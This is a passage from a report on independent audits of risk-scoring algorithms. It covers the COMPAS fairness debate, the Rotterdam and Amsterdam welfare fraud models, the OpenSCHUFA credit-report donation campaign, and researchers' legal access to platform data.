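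The BOSCO case had one effect on the authorities that did not depend on Civio obtaining the code. The transparency council, which had sided with the ministry on the code in 2019, stopped opposing Civio in the Supreme Court. By 2024 it had begun to favour access to public algorithms in general. The growing use of such programs may have persuaded the council as much as Civio's lawsuit did, but the change helps future requesters either way, because refused requests go to the council first.

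### The cost of persistence

Civio took in about €505,800 in 2025 and spent slightly more. Donations supplied 42% of its income, and it ended the year with 2,297 regular members. Another 44% of income came from grants and other private support, including money from the European fund that interviewed Cabo. Besides the BOSCO lawsuit, this budget paid for 18 major investigations published that year, maintenance of Civio's online tools (including the electricity assistant), and six other open court cases.

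Even so, Civio was under strain. Its deputy director left in 2025, and management describes periods of overload in which administrative work crowded out research and planning. Serenata lost its entire original core group within about four years, and the BOSCO case took almost twice that long to reach a final judgment. Civio could promote someone and continue its work, but a volunteer group may have no one to replace the only member who understands its lawsuit.

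Although Civio won, the Supreme Court left each side to pay its own expenses at every stage. It did cancel the order that Civio cover the costs of its failed appeal. A group with no reserves would have to find the money for three rounds in court, which it could not recover even by winning, and would run a real chance of having to pay the government's costs if it lost. The next group should have less to prove. Civio has translated the judgment into English and put its legal filings online, so others can copy the arguments for similar requests.

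## Journalists test risk scores in Florida, Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Civio could check BOSCO against a regulation. But a risk score estimates how likely someone is to commit a crime or claim a benefit wrongly, and no law fixes the right score for a particular person. An auditor can judge the scores only statistically, by comparing many people's scores with what those people later did, or by comparing the scores of different groups. Salaried journalists did this for a criminal-justice score in Florida and for welfare scores in Rotterdam and Amsterdam. They saw far more of the software in the Dutch cities, but in Florida they had a record of how the predictions turned out, which Rotterdam never gave them.

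### Florida: a reoffending score and public records

COMPAS is a commercial program that rates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In Broward County, Florida, most people entering jail answered its questionnaire and received scores from 1 to 10. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2014, US Attorney General Eric Holder asked the federal Sentencing Commission to study racial bias in such scores. The commission never did so, according to ProPublica's *How we decided to test racial bias in algorithms*. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, ran its own test and published it in May 2016.

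ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters chose Broward County partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. With one request to the sheriff's office, they obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, of whom 11,757 had been awaiting trial. They could not tell from the scores alone whether COMPAS was right, so they downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. Misspelt names and wrong dates caused some false matches, 3.75% in a random sample of 400.

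A defendant counted as a reoffender if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years. Traffic tickets did not count. The main comparison covered 7,214 people and treated every score above "low" as higher risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Non-reoffenders with a higher-risk score | 805 (45%) | 349 (23%) |
| Reoffended | 1,901 | 966 |
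| Reoffenders with a low-risk score | 532 (28%) | 461 (48%) |
| All defendants with a higher-risk score | 2,174 | 854 |
| Higher-risk defendants who reoffended | 1,369 (63%) | 505 (59%) |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants higher risk almost twice as often as white ones (false positives). Among those who did reoffend, it had given white defendants low-risk scores much more often than black ones (false negatives).

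ProPublica also compared defendants who were of the same age group and gender and had similar criminal histories and the same later criminal record. Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher-risk score. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the comparison adjusted for only a handful of factors, while the COMPAS questionnaire has more than 130 questions.

Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that the score was equally predictive for black and white defendants. In each group, about 60% of those with a higher-risk score reoffended. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value, or PPV, and a score with the same PPV for every group has "predictive parity". A judge has good reason to want predictive parity, because she sees a defendant's score without knowing whether he will reoffend. If "higher risk" meant a 60% chance of a new arrest for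 one race and 40% for another, she would have to interpret the label according to race.

ProPublica replied that defendants have a different interest. Someone who is not going to reoffend wants to know the chance of getting the wrong label, and that chance depended heavily on race. But ProPublica confused the two measures in its reply when it described the 45% as the share of black higher-risk defendants whom COMPAS had misclassified. That share is 37% (805 out of 2,174), slightly lower than the 41% for white defendants.

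### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two measures are tied together by arithmetic:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate and FNR is the false negative rate. PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.

The formula comes from counting people. In a group of 1,000 defendants with a base rate of 50%, 500 will reoffend. A score with a false negative rate of 40% flags 300 of them. If its PPV is 60%, those 300 are 60% of everyone flagged, so the score must flag 500 people in all, 200 of them wrongly. Those 200 are 40% of the 500 people who will not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 40%.

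In a group with a lower base rate of 40%, but the same PPV and false negative rate, the score flags 240 of the 400 reoffenders and 160 of the 600 people who will not reoffend, a false positive rate of only about 27%. A flagged person is equally likely to reoffend in either group, and the score misses the same proportion of reoffenders, but someone who would not reoffend is much more likely to be flagged in the group with the higher base rate.

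In ProPublica's data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 for both races, those base rates would produce false positive rates of about 42% and 26%. Much of the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica found would therefore have appeared in any score for which the other two measures were equal across races. COMPAS also rated white reoffenders as low risk more often than black reoffenders, which widened the gap further.

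Four groups of researchers, working separately, concluded that no score could satisfy both sides while base rates differed, according to ProPublica's *Bias in criminal risk scores is mathematically inevitable, researchers say*. The only exception would be a score that predicted perfectly, which nobody has. Northpointe therefore didn't make an avoidable mistake, but that doesn't make its definition of fairness the right one. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and reinterpreted the COMPAS scores so that they were wrong equally often about non-reoffenders of both races. The PPV then stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for black defendants. A court that preferred this version would wrongly label fewer black defendants, but would have to accept that the label predicted reoffending less reliably for white defendants than for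 black defendants.

The base rates are also questionable because they count arrests. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% reflects policing. Predictive parity then means only that the score predicts arrests equally well for both races.

### An error that went unnoticed for three years

ProPublica put its data online, and it became perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a serious mistake in the data by plotting the dates when defendants were scored. ProPublica's arrest records ended on 1 April 2016, so only people scored by 1 April 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica correctly dropped people scored after that date who had no new arrest, but it kept 998 who did have one.

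The extra reoffenders raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. They did not change the false positive rates, which depend only on people who did not reoffend. The false negative rates barely changed either, so ProPublica's main finding still held.

The correction hurt Northpointe's defence more. The PPV fell from 63% to 55% for black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants. The gap between the races grew only slightly, but almost half of all defendants with a higher-risk score had not reoffended within two years. Northpointe had used the same data in its rebuttal and had also missed the mistake.

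Barenstein was an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission but did this work independently of the job. Checking somebody else's published data suits volunteers because it needs no records request or cooperation from the operator. In this case, it mainly required a close look at some dates. Collecting the data was much harder. ProPublica's data editor, Jeff Larson, told the podcast Data Stories that the team worked on the story for about a year. Four reporters wrote it, and the criminal records alone took six months. In *What journalists can do to hold algorithms to account*, a member of the team names database queries and web scraping (collecting data from websites automatically) among the key skills, and thinks journalists can teach themselves both.

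ProPublica found a real problem, and its evidence survived years of hostile checking, but Broward County officials said they had changed nothing about how they used COMPAS, either after the investigation or after the research that followed. Corbett-Davies et al. (2016) noted in the *Washington Post* that the Wisconsin Supreme Court cited the controversy in a ruling that upheld the use of COMPAS in sentencing. The investigation did give defence lawyers an argument. The Wisconsin State Public Defender (2017) reposted ProPublica's article on the mathematical findings and recommended the research as support for challenging COMPAS on grounds of racial bias.

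### Rotterdam: getting hold of the model

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021 it ranked them with a machine learning model it built with the consultancy Accenture, and each year it investigated roughly the 1,000 with the highest scores. In some investigations officials only checked bank statements, but in others they visited people's homes and reportedly counted the toothbrushes. People could lose their benefits or end up with a large debt to the city because of small errors.

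Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) reports that the newsroom sent over 100 information requests in a dozen countries in its search for such systems. Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023), a later account by the team, mentions only eight countries. Rotterdam was the only city to hand over its model file, the part of the software that calculates the scores.

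The reporters learned to request information in stages. They usually began by asking an agency's press office a few questions to find out whether the agency used machine learning and how cooperative it was likely to be. If the agency seemed reluctant, they requested technical documents first and the code and data later, because officials could reject a request for everything at once as too broad.

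Rotterdam released its source code and documentation fairly readily but resisted releasing the model file for a year, making the usual argument that disclosure would help fraudsters. The reporters answered that the score depended mostly on things people can hardly change, above all age. In September 2022 an independent committee heard the appeal, and its chairwoman asked whether the city could send her the model as a PDF. Days later the city agreed to release the file. The reporters had been negotiating with officials throughout and believe they would never have got it through the legal procedure alone.

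Rotterdam refused to release the records of past investigations used to train the model. Instead, it sent a web page of charts summarising each variable. The reporters found the actual records in the page's code, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city called this a mistake and asked them to delete the data. After consulting privacy experts and media lawyers, the reporters kept the data in a secure location until publication, relying on exemptions for journalism in European data-protection law. Volunteers who received such a file would need similar advice, probably at short notice.

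Feathers points out in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that six years still passed between the model's first use and a full public account of it. In the United States, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a non-profit, obtained government contracts that required a vendor to test its fraud-detection product. When the center asked for the results, agencies stalled or called them proprietary.

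### Changing one trait at a time

Rotterdam's model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. It consisted of 500 decision trees, each of which sorted people using up to nine questions, such as "Is your gender female?", and produced a number. Later trees corrected the mistakes of earlier ones, and the model combined all the numbers into a score between 0 and 1. Nobody could work out the effect of a single trait by reading 500 trees, but the reporters could run any records through the model and see the resulting scores.

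Lighthouse Reports, working with the magazine WIRED, compared groups in two ways. The reporters first scored the real training records and compared, for instance, the women with the men. A difference might come from gender or from something else that differed between the two groups, such as age. They then scored two copies of the whole dataset that were identical except that everyone was listed as male in one and female in the other. Only the gender entry could explain a difference between a person's two scores.

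Some traits had to change together. A parent must have at least one child, for example. The reporters found more than 130 such links. They repeated the tests on artificial records that resembled the real ones, in case it mattered that the model had been trained on the real ones, and the results mostly agreed. Like the city, they treated the top 10% of scores as high risk.

| Trait | Comparing people as they are | Changing only that trait |
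|---|---|---|
| Gender | Women's average score is 0.01 higher than men's | Women's average score is almost 0.02 higher |
| Dutch language requirement | People who have not passed are almost twice as likely to be high risk | They are more than 1.5 times as likely |
| Parenthood | Parents' share of the high-risk group is almost 1.7 times their share of the data | The factor falls to 1.09 for parents of one child |

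The gender effect looks small, but a small change in score can move many people over a cutoff, and women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be rated high risk. Parenthood itself had little effect. Most of the difference between parents and other people came from related facts, such as the length of their relationships. Language mattered much more. When the reporters changed all the entries about Dutch proficiency together, people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to be rated high risk as people with good Dutch. The Netherlands Institute of Human Rights regards selecting people by language as indirect discrimination by origin, so using language in this way may have been illegal.

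Traits also affected scores in combination, and nobody could test every combination of 315 variables. The team chose realistic profiles with the help of reporting in the city, including more than a dozen interviews with people who had been investigated for fraud. A migrant mother with poor Dutch was more than five times as likely to be rated high risk as a single Dutch man. After the tests showed that single migrant mothers scored especially high, three reporters from Lighthouse and Vers Beton, a local publication, spent weeks at informal mothers' groups looking for women willing to describe how an investigation had affected them.

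Lighthouse's tests prove that the Rotterdam model raised scores for being female or speaking poor Dutch. They can't establish whether it was wrong about those people more often than about others, which was the question at the centre of the COMPAS dispute. Rotterdam withheld the labels that recorded which past investigations had found a violation, so Lighthouse could not calculate false positive rates for men and women. Lighthouse acknowledges that some groups may really have broken the rules more often.

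Other evidence of poor design did not depend on that missing information. Age influenced the score more than anything else, and younger people scored higher, yet the training data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. The city's own evaluation found the model only 50% more accurate than picking people at random. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the performance figures, called it "essentially random guessing", which is a little harsh. Random checks found some irregularity in about 21% of cases, so checks guided by the model might find one in about 32%. That would be a real gain, but a small one given that the city ranked 30,000 people using details of their private lives.

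### Who did the work, and who stopped the system

Lighthouse spent nearly two years gathering the material and another six months turning the results into articles with WIRED. The team says it needed no AI specialists, only a small group of data reporters and reporters with local contacts. But a panel of academic experts, including Chouldechova, reviewed the method, and a WIRED data reporter looked for flaws in it. The city had three weeks to respond before publication, far longer than journalists usually allow, and accepted the overall findings of bias.

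Rotterdam had suspended the model in mid-2021, well over a year before the investigation came out in March 2023. Several later accounts get this order wrong. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a story by Lighthouse and its partners, credits the investigation with eventually forcing the suspension. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) also dates the end of the system to 2023 in its summary, although its own table has the system in service only until 2021. Rotterdam says it suspended the model because internal tests had found bias that it could not remove after changing the variables four times. The reporters' early requests may have added some pressure, but there is no evidence that they caused the decision.

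The investigation publicly confirmed what the city had found privately, and it gave other investigators a working method. Rotterdam welcomed the findings but declined to share details of the replacement model it was developing, so anyone who wanted to check that model would have to start again.

Van Schie and colleagues argue that outsiders could have spotted the bias sooner and more cheaply by reading the list of variables. A Rotterdam alderman published the list in a letter in August 2021. It included a mother's age at the birth of her first child, her number of children and the length of her current relationship. Anyone who knew the history of Dutch welfare policy, with its suspicion of single and migrant mothers, might have objected at once. A volunteer group could do this kind of reading. But the list ranks variables by importance without showing whether each one raises or lowers a score,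 so it gives reason to ask questions but doesn't prove discrimination. Reading the variables also gives little warning of bias in a model that leaves out sensitive traits, as Amsterdam's did.

### Amsterdam: an attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. The model would screen each new welfare application and flag those that deserved investigation. City officials hoped it would flag fewer people than caseworkers did and find more genuine errors. It used 15 facts about the applicant, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, but excluded gender, nationality and age. The designers also chose a type of model whose predictions people could trace and explain.

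Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for the documents in January 2023 and was surprised to get them immediately. According to Lighthouse's *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city's disclosures included its code, technical documents and, eventually, results for real applicants. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the reporters designed tests for city staff to run and received the totals. These showed how many flags were right and wrong by gender, age, nationality and parenthood, information the reporters had lacked in Rotterdam.

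Under this arrangement the reporters had to trust the city not to invent the figures. They saw no sign that it had, and the results largely matched its unpublished internal reports. But the city failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results exactly, and an outsider who can't see the records has no way to find out why.

The figures for the first version of the model show the same conflict that divided ProPublica and Northpointe.

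| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 53% | 35% |
| Share of all applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 18% | 14% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 44% | 26% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those it flagged (1 − PPV) | 33% | 40% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The city had to choose, and decided to equalise the share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged. It reasoned that no group should bear more than its share of needless investigations, because they harm the people investigated. It considered the last measure more a matter of efficiency.

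### How the bias moved

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city had also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do before they automate a decision, and found that caseworkers tended to err in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

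To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in its training. Among applicants who had deserved investigation, they gave non-Western cases less weight and Western cases more. Among those who had not, they did the reverse. This weakened the link the model had learned between facts typical of non-Western applicants and a need for investigation. When they tested the new version on the same applications, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants had almost disappeared. But the gap between parents and other applicants had grown. The city had not checked for this, and only Lighthouse's analysis revealed it.

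Between June and August 2023, the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. The bias had reversed, and the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people to investigators than the caseworkers had, and was barely better at picking the right people to investigate.

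Lighthouse can explain the excess of flags. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged around 7% of people, so the model greatly overestimated wrongdoing. A higher cutoff would have fixed that. The reversal is harder to explain. Chance may have contributed, since 1,600 applications leave few mistakes in each group, and applicants in the summer of 2023 may have differed from those of two years earlier. The correction worked on old applications but failed on new ones, so a single audit before launch would have found the model fair.

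Some people had objected from the start without access to the software. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to drop age and several other variables. In March 2022 it called for an end to the project, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that evening out errors between nationalities could leave some groups, such as migrant women, worse off. The city went ahead, and its project manager thought there was "too much emotion" in the council for it ever to agree.

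### Why Amsterdam stopped

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. The project team wanted another year to improve the model, but it could not assure him that the model did not discriminate. He later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm, and that critics would have been right to attack him. The city estimates it spent €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy Deloitte.

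The journalists did not cause this decision either. They spent eight months on their tests and published in June 2025, more than a year and a half after the pilot ended. Officials knew from January 2023 that reporters were examining the project, and a politician who expects criticism may act sooner. But the city found the reversal through its own monitoring, which also produced most of the reporters' data. The journalists contributed an independent check, the finding about parents, and a public record of the trade-offs that other cities can consult.

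Amsterdam went back to using caseworkers, though its own analysis had found their decisions biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the process, then postponed it several times. Smart Check's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, was last changed in September 2025. It lists the model as out of use but still includes the city's claims from before the pilot that the model treats almost all groups more equally than caseworkers do and is better at choosing whom to investigate.

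## Germany: thousands of people donate their credit reports

The reporters in Florida and the Netherlands relied on information requests, which do not apply to SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, because it is a private company. Its score estimates how likely a person is to pay their bills, and banks, landlords and phone companies check it before signing a contract. SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv).

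German law did entitle each of those people to a free copy of their own data. In early 2018 AlgorithmWatch and another non-profit, Open Knowledge Foundation Germany, launched OpenSCHUFA, a campaign that asked people to order their copies and donate them. One person's report reveals little about how SCHUFA calculates a score, but the organisers hoped to learn from thousands of reports which facts raised or lowered it.

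### From 30,000 requests to about 2,000 reports

A donor had to order the report, wait several weeks for it to arrive by post, photograph it and upload the pictures. The organisers had raised money from the public for software that turned the pictures into data. According to OpenSCHUFA's crowdfunding page, they would also use the software to ask for the donor's age, gender, country of birth, income and postcode.

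| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Data requests the campaign generated, to all companies | 100,000 |
| Requests to SCHUFA | More than 30,000 |
| Reports donated | More than 3,000 |
| Reports the journalists analysed | About 2,000 to 2,800 |

The first three figures come from Open Knowledge Foundation (2018). Sources differ on the last one. Elmer, describing the work at the magazine Der Spiegel in *Algorithms in the Spotlight*, counts about 2,800 reports, while AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box* puts the number analysed at roughly 2,000. Some of the difference is probably reports that the journalists received but could not use.

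About nine in ten people dropped out between ordering a report and uploading it, the largest loss at any stage. CJR's *What a report from Germany teaches us about investigating algorithms* (2019) explains that OpenSCHUFA did not collect email addresses, to protect donors' anonymity, so it could not remind people to upload their reports when they arrived by post. Patrick Stotz, a data journalist at Der Spiegel, thought afterwards that the project should have given people the option to leave an email address.

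In May 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European law meant to strengthen people's rights over their data, began to apply. SCHUFA responded by putting less information in its free reports, and the organisers could not use any issued after that. They had to give up their plan to appeal to groups missing from the sample.

The donors were volunteers, but each gave only a little time. Staff at the two non-profits ran the campaign, and salaried data journalists at Der Spiegel and Bayerischer Rundfunk (BR), the Bavarian public broadcaster, did the analysis. The newsrooms kept some distance from the non-profits because they did not want to depend on a crowdfunded campaign that already had a view of SCHUFA.

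### What the journalists found

The clearest finding concerned old versions of the score. SCHUFA sold separate scores for banks, phone companies and other trades, and several versions of each were in use at once. Reports from before May 2018 listed them together, so the journalists could compare two scores for the same person. In one case, versions 2 and 3 differed by up to 10 per cent. In the summary *Why Algorithmic Accountability Reporting Is So Important*, Köppen (2020), the head of BR's data team, notes that SCHUFA described the newer versions as more accurate on its website. A bank that still bought an old version could therefore turn a customer down because of a score that SCHUFA itself considered less accurate.

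The journalists also found that SCHUFA often knew very little about the people it scored. It had at most three pieces of business information on almost a quarter of the people in the sample, yet it published scores to two decimal places. Older people, women and people who rarely moved house tended to score better.

Der Spiegel later passed the data to a student, waackph, whose *MA Social bias in scoring* compared people with otherwise similar records. Age still made a clear difference in the bank and mail-order scores, but the advantage for women appeared mainly in the older versions and almost vanished in version 3. Living in the former East Germany made no significant difference.

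Open Knowledge Foundation called the scoring procedure "broken" because some people with no debts or defaults on file had bad scores. That evidence is not enough to support the claim, because a score is a prediction, and facts other than past missed payments may help predict future ones. Showing that these scores were wrong would require knowing whether the people later paid their bills. Credit reports do not contain that information, just as the Rotterdam records did not show which investigations had found a violation.

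### SCHUFA's objections

SCHUFA attacked the campaign as soon as it began. *Wer die Scoreformel offenlegen will, leistet Vorschub für Missbrauch und Betrug* (bank und markt, 2018) reprints its statement, in which SCHUFA argues that only people who want to manipulate their score need to know the formula. It also cites a 2014 ruling in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that the formula was a trade secret. SCHUFA's position is stronger than the Spanish government's was with BOSCO, because SCHUFA earns its money from scores and has competitors who could copy them.

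The statement pointed out that AlgorithmWatch received money from the Bertelsmann Foundation, which has ties to a group that owns a rival credit agency. Readers deserved to know this, but the funding doesn't affect whether two versions of a score disagree. SCHUFA's privacy warning was more serious. A report lists loans, bank accounts and credit cards, and a thief could use it to impersonate the donor. AlgorithmWatch's *OpenSCHUFA* promised donors that the project wanted only the main table of the report, without names, birth dates or addresses, and would encrypt the upload.

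According to PYMNTS's *Activists To Use GDPR To Get Data From German Credit Scoring Company*, SCHUFA also told Reuters the campaign was misleading because the authorities already had its method. Open Knowledge Foundation replied to this kind of argument by citing BR's reporting that SCHUFA itself paid for the expert reports meant to check it. SCHUFA answered the journalists' questions at length but forbade them to quote or summarise the answers.

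After publication, the dispute turned to the sample. bank und markt's *Neue Diskussion um die Schufa-Scores* (2018) reports SCHUFA's calculation that the donors were 0.0042% of the 67.5 million people on its books. That small share matters little, because the precision of a random sample depends on how many people are in it and hardly at all on the size of the population. A random sample of 2,800 would give most percentages to within about two points. The problem was that the donors had chosen themselves, so that margin doesn't apply to their data.

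### Why more donors would not have solved the problem

Self-selection bias arises when the people who join a study differ from those who stay away in a respect that the study is trying to measure. Imagine a credit agency with 100,000 people on file. A campaign collects 1,000 reports, and 100 of them contain an error. Any of these situations would produce that result:

| People with an error | Share of them who donate | Share of everyone else who donates | Reports donated | Donated reports with an error |
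|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1%) | 10% | 0.9% | 1,000 | 100 |
| 10,000 (10%) | 1% | 1% | 1,000 | 100 |
| 20,000 (20%) | 0.5% | 1.1% | 1,000 | 100 |

The campaign has proved that errors affect at least 100 people. But the true rate might be 1%, 10% or 20%, and the 1,000 reports are not enough to tell which. Doubling the number of donors would not help if the same sorts of people came forward, since 200 errors in 2,000 reports is the same rate.

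The editors of bank und markt suspected that people with poor scores were overrepresented because they had more reason to donate. That is plausible, but the opposite bias is also possible. Open Knowledge Foundation acknowledged that its donors came mainly from certain social milieus. If these donors were educated people who follow digital-rights campaigns, the sample may have missed many of the people with the worst scores.

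This problem affects some findings more than others. When two versions of a score disagree about the same person, it doesn't matter why that person donated. The comparison between young and older men is weaker. If young men donated mostly because they were angry about a bad score, and older men donated out of general interest, young men would look worse off than they are. Adjusting the sample to match the ages of the German population would not fix this, because the young donors would still be unrepresentative of young men. The finding is probably right anyway, because bank und markt did not dispute that young men scored lower, and defended the lower scores on the ground that young men get into unmanageable debt more often.

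### What has changed since 2018

Germany's consumer minister responded to the articles by calling for a right to know which facts go into a score and how much each one counts. Elmer later wrote that politicians had not fundamentally changed how they dealt with such systems. SCHUFA did decide to retire version 1 in June 2018 and version 2 in June 2019. The first date was five months before the journalists published, so they can't take credit for it.

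The courts did more. On 7 December 2023 the European Court of Justice ruled, in the case of a woman who had been refused a loan, that SCHUFA's scoring counts as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the result. People then have a right to human review and to contest the outcome. The same day, the court ruled that credit agencies may not keep records of a completed personal bankruptcy for longer than the public register does. vzbv adds that, under the court's case law, companies can no longer refuse an explanation merely by invoking trade secrets. Logan's *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules* reports that a man in Bremen has since won his own case against SCHUFA. A new German law with detailed rules on scoring was due to apply from November 2026.

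SCHUFA replaced its score in March 2026. *SCHUFA 2026 update*, Miller's guide for newcomers to Germany, describes a scale of 100 to 999 points based on 12 factors. People can now see their data online for free and recalculate the score themselves. OpenSCHUFA had tried to work out these factors from thousands of photographs. The campaign, the court cases and the new law all put pressure on the company, and nobody has shown how much the campaign contributed.

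Knowing the factors is not enough to judge whether they are good ones. Between March and May 2026, consumer advice centres collected complaints from people whose rating had dropped under the new system although nothing in their lives had changed. One man with more than €300,000 in available money and no debts scored 695. Others objected that the score penalised them for moving house or switching banks. vzbv says these cases cannot show how common such problems are, for the same reason that OpenSCHUFA's could not. For example, checking whether people who have just moved really default more often would require SCHUFA's records of who paid.

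In July 2026 two German news organisations, NDR and the Süddeutsche Zeitung, revealed that SCHUFA had kept millions of records it should have deleted. The Vienna-based privacy non-profit noyb says SCHUFA used these records for tests on behalf of its customers and left them out when people asked for their data. In August noyb sent the company a formal warning (Reuter 2026, *Datenschützer mahnen Schufa ab*). SCHUFA rejected the accusations, and noyb announced it would sue.

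This is a problem for data donation generally. Donors can only pass on what the company sends them, so investigators have to trust that the reports are complete. noyb estimates that 1.6 million people a year received incomplete answers, and none of them could have noticed this by reading their own report.

### How platforms can stop the work

SCHUFA could criticise OpenSCHUFA but not prevent it, because the law required SCHUFA to send people their reports. Social media companies have more control over such projects. Their feeds change by the hour, so researchers usually ask volunteers to install a browser extension that records what they see. Before Germany's 2017 election, for example, about 4,400 people let an AlgorithmWatch extension run searches on their computers and donated almost six million Google results. Der Spiegel's analysis found little sign that Google was tailoring results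 to people's tastes. But such an extension works inside a company's service, and the company can declare it a breach of the terms of use.

In October 2020, Facebook demanded that New York University stop its Ad Observatory project. By then, about 6,500 volunteers had installed the project's browser extension, which copied the political advertisements they saw and Facebook's explanation of why it had shown those ads. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and others on the project. This also cut them off from Facebook's advertising archive and from CrowdTangle, a tool they needed for research on misinformation.

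Facebook argued that the extension collected data about people who had not agreed to it, and that a privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obliged it to act. The researchers answered that these people were advertisers, whose names Facebook itself displayed. Facebook had reason to be careful with outside researchers, since the settlement followed the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which an academic had passed on the data of millions of users. But two days after the ban, an FTC official wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement did not bar Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, which left the company without its main legal excuse.

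AlgorithmWatch had a similar experience with Instagram, which Facebook also owned. About 1,500 volunteers installed an extension that recorded which posts appeared at the top of their feeds. In 2020 AlgorithmWatch reported that a picture of a woman in underwear or a bikini was 54% more likely to appear in the feed than the accounts' posting habits would predict. Facebook called the method flawed. In May 2021 Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke Instagram's terms and possibly the GDPR, and that Facebook would have to move to "more formal engagement" if they could not resolve the matter. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue, but Facebook denied making one. AlgorithmWatch closed the project in July and deleted the data because it did not think it could afford a lawsuit against a company that large.

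Neither dispute reached a court that could decide who was right. A safe harbour, which protects good-faith testers from legal action and account bans, would remove much of the risk of continuing to test.

### A legal right to platform data

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give researchers data for studying "systemic risks", such as threats to elections, public health or children. It does not protect browser extensions. Researchers can get the data through two routes, which have different conditions.

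The first covers data that the public cannot see, such as how a platform ranks posts. Researchers apply to a national regulator, usually Ireland's, because many of the companies have their European headquarters there. An applicant must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who pays for the work, keep the data secure and publish the results free of charge. A civil-society group can count as a research organisation if scientific research is one of its main activities, but an unaffiliated volunteer does not qualify. The detailed rules for this route took effect only in October 2025.

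The second route covers data that is publicly visible on the platform but hard to collect in bulk. Applicants don't have to belong to a research organisation, and the law expressly includes researchers at non-profits. Its wording does not exclude people working alone. But applicants still have to apply to the platform itself, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data and explain why they need it. The platform can easily find grounds to refuse a volunteer who has no institution, data-protection officer or lawyer. Volunteers would stand a better chance if they registered an association or joined an existing one.

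Even established groups have struggled to get this data. X, formerly Twitter, refused a data request from Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin non-profit that wanted to study the campaign before Hungary's April 2026 parliamentary election. In February 2026, Berlin's higher regional court ordered X to provide access to the public data. The decision is useful to other researchers because a German court enforced the right of access directly, even though X's European base is in Ireland. Researchers therefore need not wait for a regulator to act. In December 2025, the European Commission had fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

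But an organisation still needs lawyers to use such a ruling, and speed matters when the subject is an election. The second route also would not have replaced the Instagram project, because that project depended on seeing which posts the company had chosen for each volunteer, and personal feeds are not public. None of this applies to SCHUFA, which is not an online platform.

### Donating conversations with chatbots

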